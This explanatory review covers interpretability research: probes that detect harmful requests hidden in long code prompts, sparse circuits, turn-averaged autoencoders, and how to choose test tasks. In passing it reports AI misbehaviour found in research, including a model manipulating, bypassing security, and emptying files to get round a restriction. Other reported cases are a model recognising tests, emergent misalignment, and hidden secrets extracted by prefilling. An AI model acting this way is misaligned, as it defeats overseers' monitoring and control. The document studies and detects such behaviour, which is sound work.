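An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It gives each token an attention score, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. This lets the probe concentrate on a few tokens, but every other token still gets some of the weight. A token whose score is 7 higher than every other token's gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and only 0.12% among 900,000. The attention probe missed 88% of the long harmful prompts.

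Kramár and colleagues instead describe the problem with softmax as firing too often on long text. That could happen if a harmless passage attracted most of the weight and scored highly. But their attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so their results suggest dilution instead.

### Taking a maximum

A probe that uses the highest-scoring token avoids dilution, because adding harmless text cannot lower a maximum. The MultiMax design does this with several learned vectors v₁, v₂ and so on:

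score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The drawback is that a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million did so independently, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

A compromise is to take attention-weighted averages over windows of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest average. A short harmful passage still stands out, but an isolated odd token is averaged with its neighbours. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. The best design it found also relied on maximums over tokens.

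| Probe | Training text | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | Short | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention, switched to maximum after training | Short | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Highest window | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
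| AlphaEvolve's design | Short | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The last row shows that the attention probe can work on long text if its training includes some. But activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and the extra data handling made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve's design, trained only on short text, had an overall error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained with long text.

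That comparison makes the new design look better than it is on long prompts. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, most of them made up of short prompts, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On the long prompts alone, AlphaEvolve's design missed more than three times as many harmful requests as the probe trained on long text. A developer can save most of the cost of training on long text, but still needs some to find out which design works, since the search also used long prompts to compare candidates.

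Short tests would not have revealed the problem. On standard classification datasets, where the training and test texts were alike, the plain attention probe tied with AlphaEvolve's design at the top of the ranking. The problem is also not limited to probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model that the team prompted to classify the same requests, missed 55% of the long harmful ones.

All the long harmful prompts contained a short request inside a large amount of code, and taking a maximum works best in that case. If harmful intent were clear only from many mildly suspicious passages taken together, a probe that processes ten tokens at a time might miss it.

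### Reading a long prompt from its last token

Pooling is unnecessary if the model gathers the relevant information in one place. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing 100 pairs of random identifiers or 30 documents, followed by a question about one of them. They trained probes on the last token to identify which pair or document held the answer. For the identifiers, a probe at some layer was almost always right, even when models such as Llama-3-8B answered wrongly.

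When the relevant document was in the middle of the input, the probes needed activations from later layers to locate it. The model also answered less accurately when the document was in a position where the probes needed later layers. This is a correlation, and locating a document is easier than extracting an answer from it, so the results don't show that the model had the answer and failed to use it.

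The method depends on the question at the end of the prompt, which cues the model to look for one particular item. A request to fix code doesn't cue Gemini to collect evidence of a cyberattack at the last token, which may be why monitors need to look at the whole prompt.

### Bracket counting in longer lists

Averaging can cause the same problem inside a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an example in small models trained on Python code. During training they forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, to limit how many other components each neuron can interact with. On 20 simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well.

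In one task, the model has to decide whether to close a Python list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". Gao and colleagues traced the decision through three steps:

- The embedding of each opening bracket activates a bracket detector.
- An attention head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the context. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
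- A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold and raises the logit of "]]" if it is high enough.

The second step computes the proportion of opening brackets as a substitute for their number. Two opening brackets give a proportion of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model wrongly write "]".

The model did make the predicted mistake, and its errors tracked the decline in the depth signal. The mistake occurred in the isolated circuit, the full model and dense models of similar ability. The circuit also implied the opposite mistake, which the researchers were able to produce. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment makes the model close a flat list with "]]".

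The researchers understood the calculation well enough to predict when the full model would go wrong, so their explanation carried over to long inputs even though the behaviour did not. This is a better result than a high faithfulness score on longer lists would have been, because such a score can be a side effect of the test, as it was on reworded IOI prompts.

It may be hard to repeat this for more complex behaviour. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Their diagram of the bracket circuit has only four connections, but the circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. The dense models made the same error, but that doesn't prove they use the same circuit.

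### One set of features for each turn

A more basic problem with using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on long text is the amount of output they produce, because an SAE gives a separate list of active latents for every token. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

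In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) produce one list of active latents per turn (one message from the user or the assistant) instead of one per token. They average the model's activations over all tokens in the turn and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average. Averaging tends to cancel out information about individual words but keeps a topic or tone that persists throughout the turn. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.6 million turns from real chatbot conversations, and an average of 128 latents were active per turn.

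In one example, an assistant wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The most active turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary SAE's latents represented digits and arithmetic but not the error.

The researchers then ran two broader tests on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the first, the judge saw descriptions of the active latents and had to pick the matching turn out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with ordinary latents ranked by peak activation. In the second, it compared two lists of latents and chose the one that better covered a 24-part summary of the turn. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons.

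The two results are compatible, because an unusual word can make a message easy to recognise without describing it well. But the second result is sensitive to the judge's setup. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's reply, a common way to control its format, the preference for turn-averaged latents disappeared. The preference persisted with a different judge model, and turn-averaged latents also did slightly better in a comparison based on text similarity.

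The evidence on long inputs comes from two documents of 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of a typical training turn. On one of them, a research paper about drawing realistic grass, the turn-averaged latents identified computer graphics as a topic, while the ordinary latents didn't. Der and colleagues picked these two documents from around 50, so the results show that the method can work at this length but not how reliably.

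Turn-averaging also shrinks attribution graphs. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens and SAEs at four layers, it cuts the number of possible nodes from 128,000 to about 5,000. Der and colleagues used such a graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a latent for attempts to override safety rules, which was linked in turn to earlier latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers.

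To check their graphs in general, the researchers added a small amount of a source feature throughout a turn and measured the change in the target feature. They tested the 40 strongest links in each of 300 conversations. The graphs nearly always predicted the direction of the change but were less accurate about its size, especially with turn-averaged latents and in longer conversations. These conversations had at most six turns, so the test supports the 14-turn explanation only indirectly. The researchers also assembled that explanation partly by hand.

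Averaging latents over a turn has the same weakness as the Gemini probe that averaged over tokens. A single harmful sentence in a very long message would barely change the average, so turn-averaged latents work better for traits that persist through a message than for brief events.

### Fewer links between tokens

Attention is another source of complexity, because the number of possible links between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train an existing model further to remove most of these links. They add a gate to every link, and the gate from token i to token j opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors that normally determine attention and σ converts their product into a number between 0 and 1. The training minimises the expected number of open gates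 while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value.

In GPT-2 small, only 0.22% of the links remained, and in OLMo-7B 0.44%. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Across all the tasks tested, including IOI prompts of about 50 words, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For example, 9 heads instead of 61 were enough to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence.

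Sparse attention also makes it easier to explain attention patterns in attribution graphs. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what made each one attend to "large".

These circuits all came from short text, since Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 64 tokens at a time and OLMo on 512. In a preliminary test of longer text, they trained sparse and dense versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a context of 8,192 tokens. The two versions retrieved a fact from a long prompt with almost the same accuracy, about 92%. The sparse model can therefore still use long text with about 0.4% of its links, but the researchers did not analyse a circuit at that length. In an 8,192-token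 text, 0.4% of the possible links is still more than 100,000 per head, and they consider texts of 64,000 tokens or more an open challenge.

Circuits found in the sparse model are simpler, but they may not explain the original. For IOI and the task of completing a war's end year, the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared only 40 to 50% of their most important heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganisation as part of the purpose, which is reasonable if people then use the sparse model.

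### Features in developers' own investigations

AI developers have begun to use features to investigate their own models. OpenAI researchers wanted to know why training GPT-4o further on bad advice could make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the researchers compared the model before and after the extra training, selected the SAE latents whose activations had changed most, and sampled many responses to test those latents.

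OpenAI reported a latent that represented a "misaligned persona". The follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that several such latents had become more active and were causally linked to the bad behaviour. It also found several helpful-assistant latents among those whose activity had fallen most, and these were causally linked to good behaviour.

This investigation is more convincing than a list of latents that look relevant, because the researchers used the original model as a control and ran causal tests to separate latents that affected the behaviour from those that merely changed alongside it. But they had caused the misbehaviour themselves and knew which training data was responsible. They also selected latents by how much their activity changed, so they could have missed one that changed only a little but had a large effect.

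Anthropic has used features to look for behaviour that nobody had planned to test. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search for training transcripts in which features were active at the 99th percentile. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In another case, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

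A person can check what the model did by reading the transcript, but the latent's label is harder to confirm. The latent was active on words such as "dishonest", so it might respond to moral vocabulary regardless of who is being described. The notes also report a more direct test, in which vectors for positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions. This is evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that their names are accurate.

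### Known answers and controls

A search through transcripts of real use can find behaviour that no one would have thought to include in a test template, such as emptying files to get round a restriction. The transcripts can also show how often a behaviour occurs and how it depends on a long history of earlier messages.

Data from models in use usually lacks a known answer for each case. If a monitor flags 100 transcripts and reviewers confirm 90, the developer knows that 10 were false alarms but not how many cases the monitor missed. Reading unflagged transcripts may not help much when the behaviour is rare. If it occurs in one of every 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no cases about 90% of the time. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling requests and then inserting them into real code, but this made the prompts less natural.

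Real conversations don't come with matched versions that differ in only one respect, so it is hard to isolate what caused an unusual activation. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrastive prompts to find relevant groups of features, which restores some of the control of a toy task. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that turns activations into text, partly because the output of SAEs and attribution graphs is hard to understand. But there is no independently known correct translation to check that text against, so controlled comparisons are still needed.

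Another useful control is a monitor that uses only the conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) includes one in its tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It compares a probe on the agent's activations, a monitor that uses the visible history (including another language model's forecasts of what will happen), and a combination of the two. If adding the activations doesn't improve the predictions, the probe may only be detecting something already apparent from the text.

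## How to choose a test task that represents the target behaviour

A test task is one that researchers use to develop or judge an interpretability method or claim. Toy tasks have known answers and matched controls, but they may have little to do with the behaviour people want to explain. Transcripts of real use show that behaviour but lack those answers and controls, so a test task has to fall somewhere between the two.

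### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind set out an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering. It also thought that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

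It advises researchers to pick a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, and then a proxy task that tracks progress towards that goal and can be tested on current models. One of its example proxy tasks is working out the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. Another is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

Nanda illustrates the idea with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, which made them usable again. The goal is to do the same with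 future models, and doing it with a current model is the proxy.

The team also recommends time-limited, curiosity-driven exploration in a setting that is likely to stay useful under several views of what matters. Nanda's group aims for two weeks of exploration, then looks for a task that could confirm what it has found. Either way, researchers should start with simple methods such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and design new ones only when these fail.

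### Objections to it

Some models are purpose-built, meaning that researchers train them to have a particular property. Anything odd in such a model may be a side effect of that training, so free exploration probably works better in an ordinary model. But a purpose-built model can be better for a narrow question about future systems. For example, people can sometimes extract a secret from a current model by writing the first words of its reply, such as "My secret is", and letting it continue. Future models may detect this trick. A developer could train a model to detect it now, then test whether methods that read the model's activations still reveal the secret.

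Another objection to proxy tasks is that researchers can end up pursuing a higher score instead of understanding the model. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting, and a proxy task measures both with the same metric. Researchers may abandon an internal method because prompting scores higher, even if the method was revealing how the model works. They also don't have to explain why an internal method succeeds when it outscores prompting.

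In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the older aim of full understanding. Gao expects future AI to be very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a technique works can better tell when it is about to fail. Gao also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of an explanation, so researchers can use those measures to track progress.

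Gao's group ablated everything outside a circuit by replacing activations with their averages over the model's whole training distribution. Unlike averages over the task's own prompts, these don't preserve the task's template. A commenter replied that no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that negative heads and heads that compensate for damage make even approximate explanations hard to trust.

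*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* proposes a standard that both sides could accept, which is to use an insight to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy one. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. A task on which prompting already works is therefore a poor choice for showing the value of looking inside a model.

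### How the MIB benchmark chose its tasks

Mueller and colleagues wanted their benchmark, MIB, to cover different kinds of reasoning, levels of difficulty and answer formats. They included indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They added two kinds of multiple-choice question that researchers had studied less, because they were concerned that methods tested repeatedly on the same tasks might improve only on those tasks. One kind is synthetic, with prompts that state, for example, that a box is brown and then ask for its colour. The other consists of school science questions. They also keep some test data private, including IOI prompts with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

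The choice of tasks limits the choice of models. GPT-2 small scored 92% on the IOI prompts but no more than 9% on any of the other tasks, so it is of little use for studying how models answer science questions.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. A method may do well at one circuit size and badly at another, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

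CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds components that help the model do the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower when the method's circuits behave like the full model, including where the model does badly. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.2 at almost every size, its CPR would be about 1.2, which looks better than the 1 for a perfect match. Its CMD would be about 0.2, which shows that the circuits differ from the full model.

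The table gives the CMD in Llama-3.1-8B for three versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The second and third versions average several gradients, taken at different inputs or activations.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easier science | Harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
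| Single gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Averaged over inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Averaged over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

On the two familiar tasks, all three methods are too close to perfect to tell apart by score. On the harder science questions, the third method's distance is twice that of the first. Someone who tested only on IOI would have had no reason to expect this difference. It may be specific to Llama, though, since the three methods tied on the easier science questions in Gemma-2-2B.

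The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 the way children learn to would carry a 1. If a researcher finds where the model stores the carry and patches in the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method produced the expected answer 66% of the time at its best layer in Llama, but every method performed at chance in Gemma. The best method did better at finding the variable for the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, with 84 to 96% accuracy.

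Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable. Evidence that language models add using heuristics and circular representations of numbers makes this plausible. A low score on such a test can therefore mean either that the method is poor or that the model doesn't use the algorithm the researchers had in mind.

### When an AI researcher has memorised the answer

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in research on finding circuits. That popularity has become a problem for testing AI agents that run interpretability experiments. An agent asked to rediscover a published circuit may have already read about it in training.

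Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model they built their agent on, could describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It listed the types of head with their layer and head numbers. GPT-5, which they used to grade the agent's explanations, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

The problem was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention recognising the task during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it still made mistakes. To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain its accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed below that level, perhaps because Claude was relying on memory or could still make out the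 real pattern.

An agent may be good at guessing a circuit's explanation even if it hasn't memorised it. For the task of tracking objects in boxes, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without running an experiment. A fairer test would use circuits whose explanations the researchers know but an agent would find hard to guess or recall.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers and deliberately left IOI out. For each transformer, researchers had written a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and trained a network to follow its steps, so the role of every component is known. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the right broad category, and another described the whole task correctly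 83% of the time. The agents' detailed descriptions of components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

These circuits have about two components on average, so success on them doesn't show that an agent could explain the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the agent explained eight of the components correctly. This test is more realistic, but it brings back the risk that Claude's training data included a description of the circuit.

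### Purpose-built models can be too easy

Researchers usually make a purpose-built model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, often on a narrow set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for instance about baking cakes. Others gave dangerous advice, hid a secret word in a guessing game or expressed a preference for cats.

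Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For one model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations during an unrelated request made the model write about baking.

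An AI agent that had this information and could prompt the models five times identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject. Broad training to follow a chat format left little or no trace. A method that uncovers a hidden property in a purpose-built model may therefore be detecting a signal that the same property wouldn't leave if it had developed in ordinary training.

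Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data reduces the problem. In tests on three small models with false beliefs, using equal amounts of each kept the agents' average grade at or below 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. But the model may also learn the intended property less well, which happened most clearly in a Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the property, though they can't rule out other artefacts of narrow training.

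### Eight criteria

The criteria below are a synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard. Each addresses a way that a test task has misled researchers or could easily have misled them.

1. Name the target behaviour before choosing the task. "Reasoning" is too vague, but "confusing two customers' orders in a long chat" tells a researcher which inputs and errors matter. The first-letter absorption score, for example, was a poor guide to which sparse autoencoder (SAE) would suit months and countries.
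2. Check that the task occurs in ordinary use, by counting examples in a sample of real text or conversations. IOI sentences appear to be rare, and heads can behave quite differently outside the prompts that researchers used to label them.
3. Test whether the examples share a mechanism. The variants that Rai and colleagues tested often didn't, even within one task.
4. Vary the length and the number of items up to the range of the target behaviour. Position alone explained entity binding only in short lists, and some probes for cyberattack requests failed on long prompts.
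5. Score whole outputs if the target behaviour produces them. A model can be steered into a new rhyme without the rest of the line preparing for it, which a score for the last word alone won't reveal.
6. Compare the method with simple baselines. These include random sets of heads from the same layers, linear probes and monitors that use only the text. SAE probes, for instance, lost to ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent.
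7. State a prediction about the harder behaviour in advance, then test it. The best example is the bracket-counting circuit, which correctly implied that a model would close long nested lists wrongly.
8. Use cases that are absent from the training data, both of the model under study and of any AI system that analyses it. Otherwise the first may recall an answer instead of working it out, and the second may recall an explanation.

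Some of these criteria conflict. For example, text from ordinary use is often in the training data, while text invented for an experiment may be unlike anything people write. Researchers can reduce this conflict by using documents written after the model's training ended, or by changing the names and facts in existing documents.

A prediction is also worth testing only if the original result is reliable. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability findings and checks whether they extend to a new model, new data or a related task. Over 90% of the 30 projects they examined had at least one problem with reproducibility, often because the code didn't run as supplied. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, so this isn't a failure rate for published research, but it is a good reason to repeat the simple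 experiment before spending months on a harder one.

### The criteria applied to five tasks

The table applies the criteria to five of the most familiar tasks. The first row gives one behaviour that each task might represent, and the answers would change for a different target behaviour.

| | IOI | Modular addition | First letter | Entity binding | Rhyming couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible target | Keeping track of characters in a story | Answering calendar questions | Detecting every case of a concept | Recalling facts from a conversation | Planning ahead in prose |
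| Ordinary use | Rare in this form | Common as calendar questions | Occasional spelling questions | Common, but less regular | Requests for verse |
| Shared mechanism | No, name order matters | Probably, within one network | Not established | No, list position matters | Not established |
| Length and number of items | Far below target | Matches target | Single words only | Up to 20 groups, mostly with simple filler | One line |
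| What researchers score | One name | The whole answer | Latents, not text | One word | The rhyme, sometimes the whole line |
| Simple baseline | Random heads | PCA, in language models | Linear probe | Equal chance for each group | Random heads |
| Prediction about harder cases | Helped with coloured objects, failed when both names repeat | Failed for months in Llama | Absorption recurred, SAE rankings changed | Position alone failed on long lists | Barely tested in prose |
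| New cases | Easy to write, but AI models know the circuit | Pairs left out of training | Mostly familiar words | Easy to invent | New lines, familiar rhymes |

Counting good answers would be misleading, because one serious mismatch can outweigh the rest. For example, testing the prediction shows that modular addition is a worse match for calendar questions than it appears.

Of the five tasks, entity binding is the most promising test of its target behaviour. Models don't use the same mechanism on every example, but researchers know a good deal about how the mechanisms vary, and they can make the task harder in small steps. Rhyming couplets differ from their target mainly because they are verse rather than prose, so a longer poem would be harder without necessarily being more like an essay.

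### A ladder of tasks for tracking facts in a conversation

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a chatbot keeps track of facts while a user plans a family holiday. Over many messages, the user mentions when each person arrives, where they want to stay and what they can't eat, and changes some of these details. The user then asks for a summary of one person's arrangements. The target behaviour is the chatbot's choice of facts for that summary, including its mistakes.

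She would first measure a sample of real conversations. A typical one might involve 15 people, three facts about each and four corrections, with 8,000 tokens between a fact and the question about it. The hardest version of her test task would match those figures. She could build up to it by adding one difficulty at a time, with a prediction for each.

| Step | What changes | Prediction to test |
|---|---|---|
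| 1 | Three people, one fact each, one-word answer | Patching the position changes whose fact the model gives |
| 2 | 15 people | Errors in the middle of the list come mostly from neighbouring people |
| 3 | Three facts about each person | Moving along the "person" direction changes the person but not the kind of fact |
| 4 | Four corrections | Ablating the heads that redirect the model brings back the old facts |
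| 5 | 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text between facts and question | Position becomes less precise, especially for early facts |
| 6 | Conversation about the same people replaces the irrelevant text | Errors come mostly from facts in nearby messages |
| 7 | The model writes a full summary | The same interventions change the same facts in the summary |
| 8 | Real conversations with new names and facts | The explanation identifies which facts the model will get wrong |

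The first few predictions come from existing work on entity binding, and the later ones are guesses that the experiment could easily refute. If the explanation fails at the sixth step, the researcher knows that relevant conversation causes a failure that irrelevant text did not. If she had gone straight from three people to real conversations, any of seven changes could have caused the failure.

At each step, she should test the circuit from the previous step before searching for a new one. Mechanistic Validity's *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, part of an online framework for evaluating circuits, gives a formula for this:

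T = M_B(C_A) / M_B(C_B)

M_B measures performance on the harder task, C_A is the circuit found on the easier task, and C_B is the circuit found on the harder one. The ratio is C_A's score on M_B divided by C_B's. In this framework, a ratio above 80% counts as evidence of a strong shared mechanism, and one below 20% counts as evidence of distinct circuits. For example, if C_A has a logit difference of 1.8 on corrected facts and C_B has 2.4, the ratio is 75%.

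That figure needs a control, because many components are necessary for almost any task. Suppose a circuit of the same size from an unrelated task reaches 1.6. The old circuit's gain over that baseline is only (1.8 − 1.6) / (2.4 − 1.6), or 25%, of the new circuit's gain. Most of the apparent transfer would then come from general-purpose components.

The logit difference is no longer enough at the seventh step. The researcher would have to generate several summaries with both the intact and the altered model, list the facts in each summary, and count how many are right, out of date or about the wrong person. Another language model could do the counting, but she should check a sample by hand.

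She also needs a simple rival explanation, such as that the model repeats whichever value the conversation mentioned last. This rule would handle corrections well but fail when the user mentions an old plan again in passing. If the rule predicts the model's mistakes as accurately as the circuit does, the circuit adds nothing to the forecast, though it may still describe the computation correctly.

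These steps all concern a single model. Trott observes that nobody has clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models, and compares the problem to psychology's long reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. A reasonable start would be to repeat the most informative steps in models of different sizes and from different developers.

### When a toy task is still the right choice

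A toy task is the better choice for studying a method when the correct answer must be known. *CircuitKIT* uses IOI to check that its six search algorithms find the expected heads in GPT-2 small, rather than another circuit that scores well. Because the expected result is familiar, a different one probably means a bug. Zhang and colleagues also used IOI to study how many paraphrases their method needs, writing 15 versions of each prompt instead of the five used for their other tasks.

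Small models also suit researchers who want to understand a model completely. In *AlgZoo*, the research group ARC released networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as challenges for ambitious interpretability. *AlgZoo* argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. It acknowledges earlier work that aimed to fully understand networks trained on modular addition, but argues that the field is still far from understanding the *AlgZoo* networks by its own standard of full understanding. If a method can't fully explain a network with a few hundred parameters, there is little reason to expect it to fully explain one with billions.

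New toy tasks are easy to make, which also makes it easier to test agents on problems they haven't memorised. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are small networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten, and the lab normally releases one each month. An agent can't have memorised the solution to a puzzle released after its training ended, although it may still guess the algorithm from the task.

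A toy task can also be enough to refute a general claim. One small network that solves modular addition without the Clock algorithm shows that the task doesn't require it, even if the network barely resembles a chatbot.
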